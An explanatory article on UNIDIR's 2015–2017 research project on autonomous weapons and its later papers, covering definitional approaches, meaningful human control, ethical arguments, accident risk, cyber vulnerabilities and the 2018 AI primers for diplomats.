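# UNIDIR's project on competing narratives about autonomous weapons, and its papers up to 2018

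## What was "Addressing Competing Narratives, Phase II"?

"The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies: Addressing Competing Narratives (Phase II)" was a research project. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva ran it from February 2015 to January 2017, while diplomats in the city were holding their first talks about autonomous weapons. No UNIDIR paper with that name has been found, although the titles of several of the institute's papers, including one from 2018, begin with the same words.

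An autonomous weapon is commonly understood as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", but Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018) pointed out in *Killer robots* that the scope of this colloquial term is debatable. States dispute the exact definition, and scholars have not settled it either. As late as November 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposed definitions fitted to particular purposes.

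Much of the argument concerns international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Many states are also required by treaty to review whether new weapons are lawful. These duties fall on people and governments, and the question is whether a commander can meet them when a machine picks the target.

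### The institute and the talks

The General Assembly founded UNIDIR in 1980 as an autonomous research body inside the United Nations. In the July 2015 annual report (United Nations, 2015), the institute's director stressed that UNIDIR was not an advocacy organisation and that its autonomy let it take up questions other parts of the UN might hesitate to confront.

The institute is autonomous, but its finances are thin. Governments and foundations pay for most of its work through voluntary contributions. According to the report for 2017 (United Nations, 2018), funders had earmarked 82 per cent of its resources for specific projects. The UN's regular budget supplied 9 per cent of revenue, enough to pay the director. UNIDIR had five permanent staff at the end of 2017, and it hired its researchers as consultants, project by project. This probably explains why its work on autonomous weapons came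 in numbered phases with changing donors.

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describe it as an umbrella treaty whose specific rules are in its protocols, of which there were five. States can add more. The CCW had 125 states parties at the end of 2018.

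Autonomous weapons first came before the UN as a human rights issue, in a report by the special rapporteur Christof Heyns. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, has recalled pressing member states to move the issue to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where she felt it belonged. Sixteen countries on the committee supported taking it up under the CCW.

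States began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The second lasted a week in April 2015, and Wareham (2015) covered it in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban. In 2016 the CCW's members replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, the official name for the subject. The group first met in November 2017, and states agreed that month that it would meet twice in 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at the April session. UNIDIR briefed the group in 2017, and the United Nations (2018) listed UNIDIR among the bodies that spoke in the general exchange of views in 2018.

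The GGE decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a recommendation, even one with wide support. The Dutch peace organisation PAX reported in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that 55 states had backed a joint statement on prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, after ten years of discussion. Under majority voting, those states could have tried to win over enough others to proceed, but in the GGE they still had to persuade the states that disagreed. An institute could therefore be useful by helping opposing states at least describe the problem in the same terms, which UNIDIR's project tried to do.

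### The title in the annual reports

UNIDIR's annual reports to the General Assembly show what the title refers to. The 2015 report has an entry for "Weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies (phase I)", which ran from November 2013 to January 2015. A second entry, dated February 2015 to January 2017, adds the subtitle "competing narratives (phase II)", without the word "addressing". Both entries are listed under the institute's programme on security and society, which also included work on military spending and the reintegration of former fighters.

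The fuller wording, "addressing competing narratives (phase II)", appears in the report for 2016 (United Nations, 2017). By then UNIDIR had moved the project to its programme on emerging security issues, alongside cybersecurity and outer space. UNIDIR listed Phase II among the projects completed in 2016, slightly ahead of the planned end in January 2017. It reported several events, expert meetings and short papers as results, and highlighted the attention they had drawn to risk and safety.

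The same report announces a Phase III without any subtitle. UNIDIR planned three kinds of work for it, all tied to the coming GGE:

- short introductory papers, or primers, on issues the group was likely to consider, with definitions as the example;
- further expert groups drawn from several disciplines, with artificial intelligence as the most important link;
- scenario games in which government experts would explore the legal, operational and ethical problems that autonomy might raise in particular parts of a weapon.

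A year later, in the report that the United Nations issued in July 2018, the project's heading was "Artificial intelligence and the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies", with no phase number or mention of narratives. For 2017, UNIDIR reported a primer on definitions, a paper on cyber vulnerabilities and a scenario exercise. For 2018, it described outreach to scientists and primers on artificial intelligence, machine learning in adversarial environments, and algorithmic bias. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) links to the project's later web page, which has the new name in its address.

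"Competing narratives" was thus the label of one two-year phase, which ended before 2018. UNIDIR's publications are consistent with this. Its list of its own work on autonomous weapons and military AI has 25 entries, dated 2014 to 2023, and none is titled "Addressing Competing Narratives". The two entries for 2018 are primers on artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias, which UNIDIR's online catalogue dates to 28 March and 22 August. The catalogue has no paper called "Addressing Competing Narratives" between January and October of that year. No archived web page for Phase II has been found, nor any work that cites the title with the date 2018, though either may exist. The 2018 UNIDIR paper with the same main title is the AI primer, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies: Artificial Intelligence*.

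### What the project was for

UNIDIR explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2017) that it preferred the word "technologies" in the main title because it wanted the broadest category available. It meant the word to cover machines, systems made up of machines, and the knowledge people use to design, organise and operate them. The phrase "increasingly autonomous" has a similar effect, since readers don't have to decide where autonomy begins.

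UNIDIR's annual reports do not define the "competing narratives" of the subtitle. The best clue is a 2016 flyer, *Understanding Different Types of Risks*, for an event at the UN's Geneva headquarters. In it, UNIDIR wrote that the project, then in its second phase, was to bring clarity to "circular and polarized discussions". This suggests that the narratives were rival accounts of what autonomous weapons are, what is worrying or useful about them, and what governments should do. None of UNIDIR's descriptions of the project mentions a survey of which states held which account.

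To bring clarity, UNIDIR set out to identify where the parties already shared common ground, what needed more study, and which other fields arms control specialists could learn from. It had said the first phase was meant to give policymakers insights and concepts for thinking about autonomy, and explicitly not specific policy recommendations. That restraint suits an institute that depends on the goodwill of governments with opposing views. It also makes the project hard to judge, because it is harder to see whether a concept helped a delegation think than whether states adopted or rejected a proposal.

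Phase II also brought in a wider range of people. UNIDIR gave priority to topics that needed input from companies, scientists engaged in research and development, and academics from other disciplines, as well as the usual CCW participants. On the panel at the April 2016 event, for example, John Borrie of UNIDIR spoke on unintentional risk, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, spoke on risk and strategic stability. Heather Roff, a scholar of the ethics of war, discussed the dangers that arise when emerging capabilities combine, and the ethicist Wendell Wallach suggested ways forward.

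### Donors, meetings and papers

Canada, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands supported Phase II of the project. The Netherlands and Switzerland had paid for the first paper, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, according to its acknowledgements. Germany alone gave the dedicated funding for the 2017 definitions primer, *Concerns, Characteristics and Definitional Approaches*. All five donors are Western states, which a sceptical delegation could have held against the project, although UNIDIR also took money from Russia and China. The size of the Phase II budget is unclear because the accounts have no breakdown by project. According to the 2017 United Nations report, Germany gave UNIDIR about $1.3 million in 2016, nearly half of all voluntary contributions, and well over half of the German money was meant for 2017.

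Phase II used the same method as Phase I. UNIDIR gathered a small group of experts from different disciplines for a closed discussion, then published what it called an observation paper, and held public events timed to the CCW's calendar. For its work on accidents, the institute held a meeting in Geneva on 7 and 8 April 2016 on technology, safety and unintentional risk. The public panel with Borrie and the others followed on 11 April, the day the third informal CCW meeting opened. UNIDIR published its paper on safety that December, dated the 12th in its catalogue. An earlier event, UNIDIR's *Considering the Drivers for the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015), covered the reasons for building such weapons.

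The project was small. UNIDIR counted 31 events and 20 publications in 2016. Judging by their titles, two of the events and one of the publications were part of this project.

The table lists the papers and main events in order. UNIDIR numbered its papers as a single series and seldom said which phase a paper belonged to, so most of the phase assignments are inferences.

| Date | Paper or event | Phase | Basis for the placing |
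| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | First paper: framing the discussion | I | Inferred: date and topic both match |
| By 25 November 2014 | Second paper: meaningful human control | I | Inferred: date and topic both match |
| 2015 | Third paper: ethics and social values | I | Inferred: topic matches, date may fall later |
| 2015 | Fourth paper: the maritime environment | I | Inferred: topic matches, date may fall later |
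| 11 November 2015 | Event: drivers of weaponization | II | Inferred from the date |
| 7–8 April 2016 | Meeting: technology, safety and unintentional risk | II | Inferred: date and reported results match |
| 11 April 2016 | Side event: different types of risks | II | UNIDIR's flyer places the project in its second phase |
| 12 December 2016 | Fifth paper: safety, unintentional risk and accidents | II | Inferred: date and reported results match |
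| 9 November 2017 | Sixth paper: primer on concerns, characteristics and definitions | III | Inferred: matches the plan for primers |
| 16 November 2017 | Seventh paper: cyber operations | III | Inferred from the date |
| 28 March 2018 | Primer: artificial intelligence | III or its successor | Inferred: UNIDIR had dropped the phase number |
| 22 August 2018 | Primer: algorithmic bias | III or its successor | Inferred: UNIDIR had dropped the phase number |

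The early papers are the easiest to assign to a phase, because the first four match the four topics UNIDIR named for Phase I. Those topics were ways to frame multilateral discussions, meaningful human control (the idea that people must keep more than nominal control over the use of force), ethics and social values, and maritime autonomy. The second paper, UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, was certainly published before Phase I ended, because in November 2014 CNAS's *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* described it as recently published. The third and fourth are dated 2015, and Phase I ran only through January of that year, so one or both may have appeared after it ended. In April 2016, UNIDIR was still advertising the maritime study as its latest paper.

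So only the safety paper belongs to Phase II by both date and subject. Yet UNIDIR reported "observation papers", in the plural, among the phase's results. It may have counted the ethics or maritime paper, if they came out after January 2015. The cyber paper may also have originated in Phase II, at least in part. It came out ten months after the phase was due to end, but in July 2015 UNIDIR's list of recent research questions already included how increasingly autonomous technologies might intersect with offensive and defensive cyber capabilities.

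## How did UNIDIR explain why the two sides talked past each other?

UNIDIR argued that people used the same words for different things because they had different worries. It set out this argument most fully in its 2017 primer on definitions, but much of it was already in three shorter papers from 2014 and 2015.

### Functions before labels

In the first paper, *Framing Discussions*, UNIDIR complained that people in the debate kept switching between things (drones, robots), a characteristic (autonomy) and uses (defence, targeting, the decision to kill). Authors often wrote in the present tense about weapons that did not exist. People also disagreed about existing weapons. Britain's Royal Air Force had called its Brimstone anti-tank missile "fully autonomous", a term others reserved for future machines. Many reports described C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds,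 as automatic, while others insisted that a person took part in every engagement.

People usually pictured autonomy as a spectrum from remote control to full independence. UNIDIR found this clear enough at the remote-control end but less helpful further along, because a weapon's place on the spectrum does not show which of its functions are autonomous. A drone may steer itself but still need a person to choose its target. Autonomy belongs to particular functions, and an operator may be able to switch it on or off. This helps explain why the project's title uses "increasingly autonomous technologies" rather than "robots", since the phrase also covers an ordinary missile or warship that gains autonomous functions one at a time.

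So governments should first ask which functions worried them, and under what conditions. UNIDIR listed seven variables to examine:

- whether the system makes its own plans or goals;
- how predictable it is;
- how precisely and how often people communicate with it;
- how deeply it can reason;
- how good its sensors are;
- where it may operate;
- what actions it can take.

The combination of a weapon's target, purpose and surroundings matters more than any one of them. Ship and base defences had worked for over 30 years with little or no real-time human control and had caused little debate. They fire at objects, for defence, in uncluttered surroundings. The same degree of autonomy in a city full of civilians would probably get a very different reception.

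UNIDIR also wanted governments to ask why armed forces want autonomy. The usual reasons include faster decisions, fewer soldiers at risk and lower personnel costs. UNIDIR doubted some of these. It pointed out that software developers are expensive too, and that many militaries had been centralising decisions to attack, so it would be odd to hand those decisions to a machine in the field. It also wanted governments to consider how a weapon might be used after its invention, because weapons meant for simple surroundings tend to end up in complicated ones.

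Its last piece of advice was to be wary of convenient labels. The label "lethal", for example, excludes a machine that fires rubber bullets. A "human in the loop" could be someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, an example UNIDIR took from the British non-governmental organisation Article 36.

UNIDIR also remarked in the same paper that the argument about autonomy was partly a proxy for arguments about other issues, including drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, fairness in war, and how people should live with machines. If so, two delegations could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about autonomous weapons.

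### Meaningful human control

The organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Supporters and opponents of autonomy had both already spoken of "human control", but Article 36 called for that control to be meaningful and to apply to individual attacks.

Others took up the phrase but dropped its ending, as UNIDIR noted in its second paper. This left unclear whether humans were to control the weapon as a whole, its "critical functions" (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or each separate attack. These are different commitments. A government could control a weapon in the sense of deciding when to deploy it, and still let it carry out attacks that no one has individually approved.

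The other words are just as vague. "Meaningful" might mean having enough time to judge and stop an attack. Some people think "control" requires an operator to make every critical decision, while others think a reliable and predictable design is enough, even if nobody watches each shot. Someone who wants to ban the weapon and someone who wants to field it could therefore both endorse the phrase.

UNIDIR still thought the idea was the best starting point available. Diplomats can discuss it without technical training, and it directs them to people's duties instead of forecasts about technology. It fits international humanitarian law and leaves room for ethics. A binding rule would need more, and on this point the paper mostly lists difficulties, such as how anyone would exercise control when an enemy jams communications or when machines on both sides act faster than people can follow.

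One possible answer is to limit how long a weapon may operate. The 1907 Hague Convention set a precedent by restricting the active life of unanchored sea mines. But operators might reactivate the weapon each time the limit expired. Limits on where a weapon may operate have a similar weakness, since armies often use weapons in places their designers did not intend. Paul Scharre had pointed out that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the CCW in May 2014. Either those standards were too strict or the weapons deserved more scrutiny than they had received.

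The first of two alternatives UNIDIR weighed was predictability, under which a weapon would be acceptable if it could be relied on to comply with humanitarian law. In theory, engineers can measure how reliably a weapon complies before it is deployed and compare the result with the conduct of soldiers. But test conditions may not resemble the battlefield, and copies by other manufacturers may perform worse. Engineers would also have to turn legal judgements into data, and UNIDIR asked whether anyone would accept an algorithm that classed all males between 15 and 45 as combatants. The approach also assumes that the law already covers every ethical concern that matters.

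The second alternative was human intent, the idea that no machine should take a life unless a person intended it. This is close to many people's objection to such weapons. But it is hard to apply because the intent could be that of the designer, programmer, manufacturer, commander or operator. If programming alone counts as intent, the requirement excludes very little.

UNIDIR concluded that "meaningful human control" was broad enough to cover both ideas, so their supporters already had common ground. That is true, but the phrase is broad because it is vague, and the same vagueness let opponents agree on the words.

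### Why legal and technical facts do not settle it

The third paper, from 2015, was about ethics and social values, which UNIDIR placed close to the core of the debate. Legal and technical work could show where technology might go and which rules might apply, but would not necessarily produce the wisdom and prudence that sound policy needs. In a 2021 review of its own research, UNIDIR quoted the paper's distinction between "can we use it?" and "should we use it?" Asking the second question does not always lead to restraint, because a weapon that reduced overall harm might create a moral obligation to use it. Governments would have to weigh that obligation against human dignity and the protection of civilians.

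The philosopher Patrick Lin, a member of UNIDIR's expert group, took the point further at the CCW that April. In *The right to life and the Martens Clause* (2015), he argued that the right to life is more accurately a right to human dignity. The Martens Clause of 1899 appeals to humanity and the public conscience to give people some protection where no treaty applies. In an essay for the American news site Defense One (2015), Lin separated such concerns from objections based on technology, such as the complaint that AI cannot reliably tell targets apart. Better sensors might answer that complaint, but they would not answer an objection about dignity.

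The International Committee of the Red Cross drew a similar distinction in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The paper presents the main ethical argument for these weapons as one about results, since greater precision might mean fewer people harmed. The argument against them is partly about process, holding that it matters how someone comes to be killed and who decided it. One delegation can therefore present evidence of a weapon's accuracy, and another can object to machines deciding to kill, without either refuting the other.

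The choice of forum favoured one of these arguments. UNIDIR pointed out in 2017 that by taking the issue to the CCW, states had framed it mainly as a matter of humanitarian law. Under that framing, a weapon that can meet the legal standards faces no further legal obstacle. Ethics remained a marginal part of the discussion. The ICRC's *The road less travelled* (2024) observed that when the GGE adopted guiding principles in 2019, it affirmed the relevance of ethics in the preamble but left ethics out of the principles themselves.

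### Definitions follow concerns

In 2014 UNIDIR advised governments to put off defining autonomous weapons, but that advice was harder to keep up once states told the GGE to identify the weapons' characteristics and work out a definition. The 2017 primer was UNIDIR's contribution to that task. Its central claim is that a person's preferred definition and preferred policy both depend on "what one is concerned about". People's concerns affect which characteristics they think are important, and the characteristics they build a definition on determine which weapons it covers. For example, someone troubled by machines killing people may be content with a definition limited to lethal weapons, while someone who fears an arms race will want to include machines that attack only other machines.

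UNIDIR sorted the concerns into ten groups:

- human rights and ethics, including whether to delegate killing to an object;
- legality, including how to review a weapon that learns;
- technology, above all whether anyone can test and verify such systems;
- proliferation and arms races;
- strategic stability, including a "flash war" in which machines leave little time between decision and action;
- dual use, where some governments feared that regulation would cut them off from civilian technology;
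- operations, since commanders may trust a system too much or too little;
- unintentional risk and safety;
- autonomy "at rest", in software that advises people, as against "in motion", in machines that act on their surroundings;
- immediacy, or whether the problem is near or distant.

The last two are really disagreements about scope. If one delegation imagines an intelligent robot soldier and another imagines a slightly smarter missile, they will disagree about how urgent the issue is before they discuss law or ethics.

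The thirteen characteristics are meant to separate terms that delegates had been using interchangeably. Several come in pairs or groups: automation and autonomy; learning, adaptation and adjustment; predictability and reliability; precision and accuracy. An archer whose arrows all land together in the outer ring is precise but inaccurate. A system adapts if it keeps learning in use, so it soon differs from the system that reviewers tested. Adjustment means only that an operator can change the system's mode, as with the Patriot air defence system.

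UNIDIR also listed optimisation (what the designers tell the machine to maximise), explainability, lethality, accountability, and the fact that machines are "agnostic" about who uses them, where and when. Another item, "systems of systems", was a possible loophole, because components that cannot select and attack targets separately may do so in combination. The remaining three items were connectivity, mobility and speed. UNIDIR regarded speed and the loss of communications as reasons for wanting autonomy, not as part of what autonomy is.

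UNIDIR identified three approaches to writing a definition in the CCW debates. The technology-centric approach describes a physical object, as CCW negotiators had traditionally done. It appears to offer a clear line between automatic and autonomous machines, and it suits diplomats used to negotiating what to include and exclude. But designers can add autonomy to almost any part of any weapon, and a definition based on today's technology soon becomes outdated. Defensive and offensive weapons may also be physically identical. Governments that do not feel confident about the technology tend to stay out of the discussion.

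The human-centred approach starts from the role that a person keeps, and it includes meaningful human control. It has the strengths that UNIDIR had found in that phrase three years earlier. Its weaknesses are that automation often changes how people behave around a system, in harmful or costly ways, and that a system is hard to test when one of its parts is a human being.

The task or functions approach classifies weapons by the jobs people have handed to them. The main example is the ICRC's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records a meeting of 20 states and 14 individual experts on autonomy in these critical functions. The approach does not depend on any particular technology or settle whether the weapons it covers should be regulated. UNIDIR acknowledged that critics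 may find it too broad, because it can include weapons already in service and because many systems far from the weapon itself now help to select targets.

### Two weapons, three approaches

Comparing two weapons shows how much depends on the choice. The comparison is not from UNIDIR, although its papers mention both weapons. The first is a ship's automatic missile-defence gun, such as the Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980. Once the crew has switched it on, it fires at incoming objects that match its programmed signatures, faster than a person could react. The second is the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that waits over an area and then strikes. It needs no human approval of the specific target, and is assumed here to match what it detects against stored signatures too.

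| Approach | Test used in this illustration | Ship's gun | Loitering munition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology-centric | Does it go beyond pre-programmed rules? | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Human-centred | Does a person lack control over the individual attack? | Borderline | Autonomous |
| Task or functions | Does it select and attack without human intervention? | Autonomous | Autonomous |

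The gun is borderline on the human-centred test because its crew is present, knows roughly what is coming and can switch it off, but may have almost no time to do so. The munition's operators know the area and the type of target, but not which target it will strike. If careful design and the decision to launch are enough for control, neither weapon is autonomous. The first row would also change under a technical test that separated defensive from offensive weapons, because the munition would then count as autonomous and the gun would not.

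The bottom row agrees with the ICRC, which said in 2018 that its definition covered weapons that protect ships from missiles, as well as some loitering munitions. Even this result depends on what "select" means. If people select the targets when they load signatures into a target library, the machine only matches, and UNIDIR thought that on this reading few weapons, if any, would ever select a target. The facts about the two weapons are the same in every row, so more technical briefings would not have settled which of them counts as an autonomous weapon.

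### Is a neutral definition possible?

UNIDIR expected supporters and opponents of the weapons to look for definitions that served their interests. Some states were also reluctant to accept a broad definition because it might cast doubt on weapons they already had. UNIDIR proposed separating description from regulation. States would first define a broad category of autonomous systems, then identify the troubling uses within it, and only then decide what to do about them. They would also use the three approaches in order, agreeing first on the human role, then on the tasks that might threaten it, and last on the technology.

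This would make a definition more neutral about policy, but not neutral about concerns. The functions approach singles out selecting and attacking targets because those tasks trouble most people, and UNIDIR thought autonomy in other tasks was unlikely to be a serious worry. Yet UNIDIR's list of concerns includes software that only advises on targets. Starting with the human role also favours some concerns over others, since it suits a government worried about responsibility better than one worried about access to civilian technology.

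Governments may also choose the policy first and then find a definition to fit it. UNIDIR came close to saying so when it noted that some parties had already announced their preferred response. The Dutch working definition, for example, covered only weapons that nobody could stop after launch, and the Dutch government saw no reason why any state would want a weapon intrinsically beyond human control. The wording alone does not show whether such a narrow definition reflects a sincere worry about losing control or is a convenient way to keep other weapons out of the discussion. Clarifying concerns can help delegations that have misunderstood each other, but it is much less useful when their interests conflict.

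### Rules first or definitions first?

UNIDIR reported in 2021 that many in the GGE considered a definition an important prerequisite for any firm rule. A ban has to specify what it bans, and the officials who review a new weapon need to know whether the ban applies to it. Without a shared definition, two governments could ratify the same treaty and exempt different weapons. According to UNIDIR, 19 states had declared support for a pre-emptive ban by October 2017, although no common definition existed, so it was fair to ask whether they all wanted to ban the same thing.

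UNIDIR had already given its reply in the 2014 papers. It warned that if states settled on technical features too early, the resulting definition might be easy to circumvent, whereas discussing functions would show which elements were essential. It added that humanitarian law treaties leave some widely shared concepts undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects".

That comparison holds for only some rules. "Unnecessary suffering" is a standard for judging any weapon, so nobody has to decide first which class of weapon it applies to. A general duty to keep meaningful human control over attacks could work in the same way, with states working out what it requires through practice. But a ban on a class of weapons has to define that class by the time states sign it. Negotiators could still agree on the kind of rule they want before they define the class, and the order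 that UNIDIR proposed in 2017 would let them do so. However, that order starts with agreement on the role of human beings, which was a large part of what divided states.

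## What did UNIDIR say the debate was leaving out?

In April 2016 UNIDIR complained that people discussing the "risk" of autonomous weapons meant the legal and ethical risks of weapons that worked as intended, and had paid little attention to weapons that went wrong. *Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016) described the neglected danger as what might happen if the weapons did not behave as their designers and operators intended. This was the main argument to come out of Phase II.

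UNIDIR did not say which side it had in mind, but its complaint fits both. A campaigner who asks who would answer for a killing by a machine may be assuming that the machine works, and so may an officer who expects it to shoot more precisely than a soldier. The complaint was a little overstated. Some opponents already worried about failure, arguing that machines could not reliably tell targets apart, and several experts raised unintended risks at the CCW that same month. But the debate did lack a general account of how such weapons might fail.

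### How complex systems fail

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) bases its account on the study of industrial disasters. It first distinguishes failures from accidents. A failure is any loss of the function the designers intended, even if it hurts nobody. An accident is a failure that causes unintended harm to people. Since weapons are supposed to harm people, an accident with one means harm to the wrong people, or at the wrong time or place.

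The theory comes largely from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled". In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot see, so it is hard to tell which part has gone wrong. Tight coupling means there is no slack, so trouble in one part immediately affects the next. A trivial fault can therefore spread before anyone understands it. UNIDIR expected at least some autonomous weapons to have both properties, or to belong to larger systems that do.

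Perrow's best-known case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. The operators did not believe some of their instruments, because the readings did not fit their idea of what the plant could do. UNIDIR added the Chernobyl meltdown, the loss of two NASA space shuttles and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, all of which happened despite careful planning, training and backup systems.

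Backups can even cause accidents. In a complicated system, every extra safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and it may tempt operators to take more risks. Aircraft have crashed or nearly crashed while their autopilots were working correctly, because the pilots were distracted or misunderstood what the autopilot was doing.

Machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following a programmer's rules, made the problem harder. In 2016 nobody could formally prove how such a system would behave, and methods for examining what it had learned were crude. Google had driven its experimental cars more than two million kilometres on real roads and still wanted much more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for a weapon that chose its own targets. Such a weapon might have permission to fire at any unidentified vehicle in an area,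 and fail to recognise an ambulance or a bus full of civilians that entered it.

High reliability theory is more optimistic. It holds that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if they make safety their priority and worry constantly about failure, as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers do. UNIDIR set out both theories but doubted that these habits would help much once a weapon was operating largely without its crew. Armed forces also have priorities other than safety. A commander may prefer radio silence to being able to monitor a weapon and shut it down, and may not want the weapon to be too predictable, since the enemy could then predict it too.

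These cases make accidents with autonomous weapons seem likely, but they don't show how often to expect them. The cases come from power stations, spacecraft and cockpits, and the theory that accidents are "inevitable" could be true whether they happen once a year or once a century.

### Why a human partner is not enough

Discussion of hazards at the CCW had mostly concerned a "responsibility gap", the fear that nobody would be answerable when a machine chose whom to attack. UNIDIR regarded accidents as a broader problem. Deciding who is to blame does not make a weapon more predictable, and system accidents happen even in organisations with robust accountability procedures. They can also happen outside armed conflict, where humanitarian law does not apply.

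Many experts proposed to manage both problems by teaming people with machines, combining the machine's speed with the person's judgement and understanding of context. UNIDIR argued that this would not be enough on its own, because automation changes the operator's job without necessarily making it easier. Aerospace researchers had found that automation could increase operators' workload while making them less aware of what was happening. People also tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, especially when time is short. Wendell Wallach, the ethicist on UNIDIR's 2016 panel, had pointed out that such teams leave the human to deal with the unexpected, and that this becomes harder as the machine becomes more sophisticated. UNIDIR feared that operators would end up as "designated scapegoats" for systems they could neither understand nor control.

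However, UNIDIR also noted that the world had come very close to using nuclear weapons more than once, and that only the intuition and initiative of individuals had prevented disaster. So people can be a valuable safeguard if they have the time and information to doubt a machine's output, but an autonomous weapon that is fast and out of contact gives them neither.

UNIDIR discussed three possible responses. Governments could ban the weapons, or suspend their development until there were agreed standards for preventing accidents, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to introduce the weapons. UNIDIR thought this was unlikely. Governments could instead set technical standards for testing, risk assessment and fail-safes, although fail-safes might turn out to be a "pipe dream". At the very least, they could discuss accidents at the CCW, which "might not solve anything" but would alert officials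 to the problem.

The idea lasted beyond the project. UNIDIR (2023), summarizing its later work, described a 2021 report, *Known Unknowns*, on failures that are certain to occur but impossible to anticipate, because battlefield data never quite match the data used in testing. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that people increasingly treat international regulation of these weapons as risk management.

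### Why the sea was expected to come first

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) explains why some experts thought that fully autonomous weapons would appear first at sea. The sea seemed "uncluttered", with few civilians to hit by mistake, and crews are expensive to keep there for long periods. Satellite navigation does not work underwater and communication is difficult, so most uncrewed submersibles need some autonomy to navigate. UNIDIR was less sure that the sea was a safe place to begin. The waters that matter most to navies, such as the Red Sea and the South China Sea, are often crowded or contested, and one naval weapon, the Aegis air defence system, had already moved to land. A submersible that keeps silent to avoid detection also cannot receive orders to stop when a war ends. If it then hit a foreign warship, it could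 start another war. UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2023) reported that technical problems still limited what such craft could do.

### Weapons made of software

An enemy can also deliberately make a weapon fail. In its 2017 paper on cyber operations, which grew out of an expert meeting in November 2015, UNIDIR described three ways hacking and autonomous weapons might affect each other.

The first is an arms race. If one country fields autonomous weapons, its rivals have a reason to learn to hack them, and the first country then has to improve its defences. Countries had few shared rules to slow this down.

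Automated systems may also react to each other in ways nobody intended. UNIDIR gave the example of two online booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other's prices until a biology textbook cost more than $23 million. Both programs were following their instructions correctly. Stock markets have had similar "flash crashes", and military systems might produce a "flash conflict" before anyone could intervene. An enemy might also trigger one deliberately.

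The third is that autonomy can make a weapon more vulnerable. If it is out of contact, its operators may not know that someone has tampered with it, and a long mission gives an enemy more time to try. Odd behaviour is also less useful as a warning. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go with the help of a move that experts had thought unimaginable. Operators who grow used to such surprises may not recognise one caused by an attack. Because weapons of the same type run the same software, they also share the same flaws, and an armed force might have to ground them all after one successful attack. Using a variety of software would limit the damage, but the weapons would then be harder to test and to operate together.

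UNIDIR had some evidence that the danger was real. In 2014 the Pentagon's head of weapons testing had found significant vulnerabilities in nearly every system tested. Those were conventional weapons, but UNIDIR saw no reason why autonomous ones would be immune.

All this was awkward for the CCW, whose members were used to discussing physical objects. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not obviously exclude a cyber operation that selects and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy does exclude such operations, but people familiar with its drafting told UNIDIR that this was done to save time, not on principle. Traditional arms control also suits software poorly, because anyone can copy software at almost no cost and governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their code.

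The UN already had a separate series of expert groups on cyber security. They had only 15 to 25 member states, met behind closed doors and usually involved different officials. UNIDIR still advised against merging these talks with those on autonomous weapons, because cyber operations raise questions about the meaning of "territory" and "armed attack" in the UN Charter that physical weapons do not. It wanted diplomats in each set of talks to keep the other subject in mind, and governments to bring in more computer scientists. But it proposed no body or procedure to connect the two sets of talks.

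### Two primers for diplomats

By 2018 many delegates were struggling to keep up with news about AI. UNIDIR's March primer was for readers without technical training, and its most useful point was that intelligence and autonomy are different. Intelligence is the ability to work out the best way to reach a goal, while autonomy is the freedom to carry it out. A chess grandmaster whose hands are tied is very intelligent but has little autonomy. UNIDIR explained that machines do not become autonomous just by becoming more intelligent, because people decide how much freedom to give them.

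The primer described all existing AI as "narrow" and "brittle". DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but its makers had to train a separate copy for each game. AI systems could rarely transfer a skill from one task to another, so people had to know where it was safe to use them. Using a trained system took far less computing power than training it. AlphaZero needed more than 5,000 specialised chips for training but only four to play, so many groups could use systems they could not have built. UNIDIR saw no near-term danger from machines far more intelligent than people. It reported that researchers forecast a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 45 years, but advised readers to be sceptical of all such predictions.

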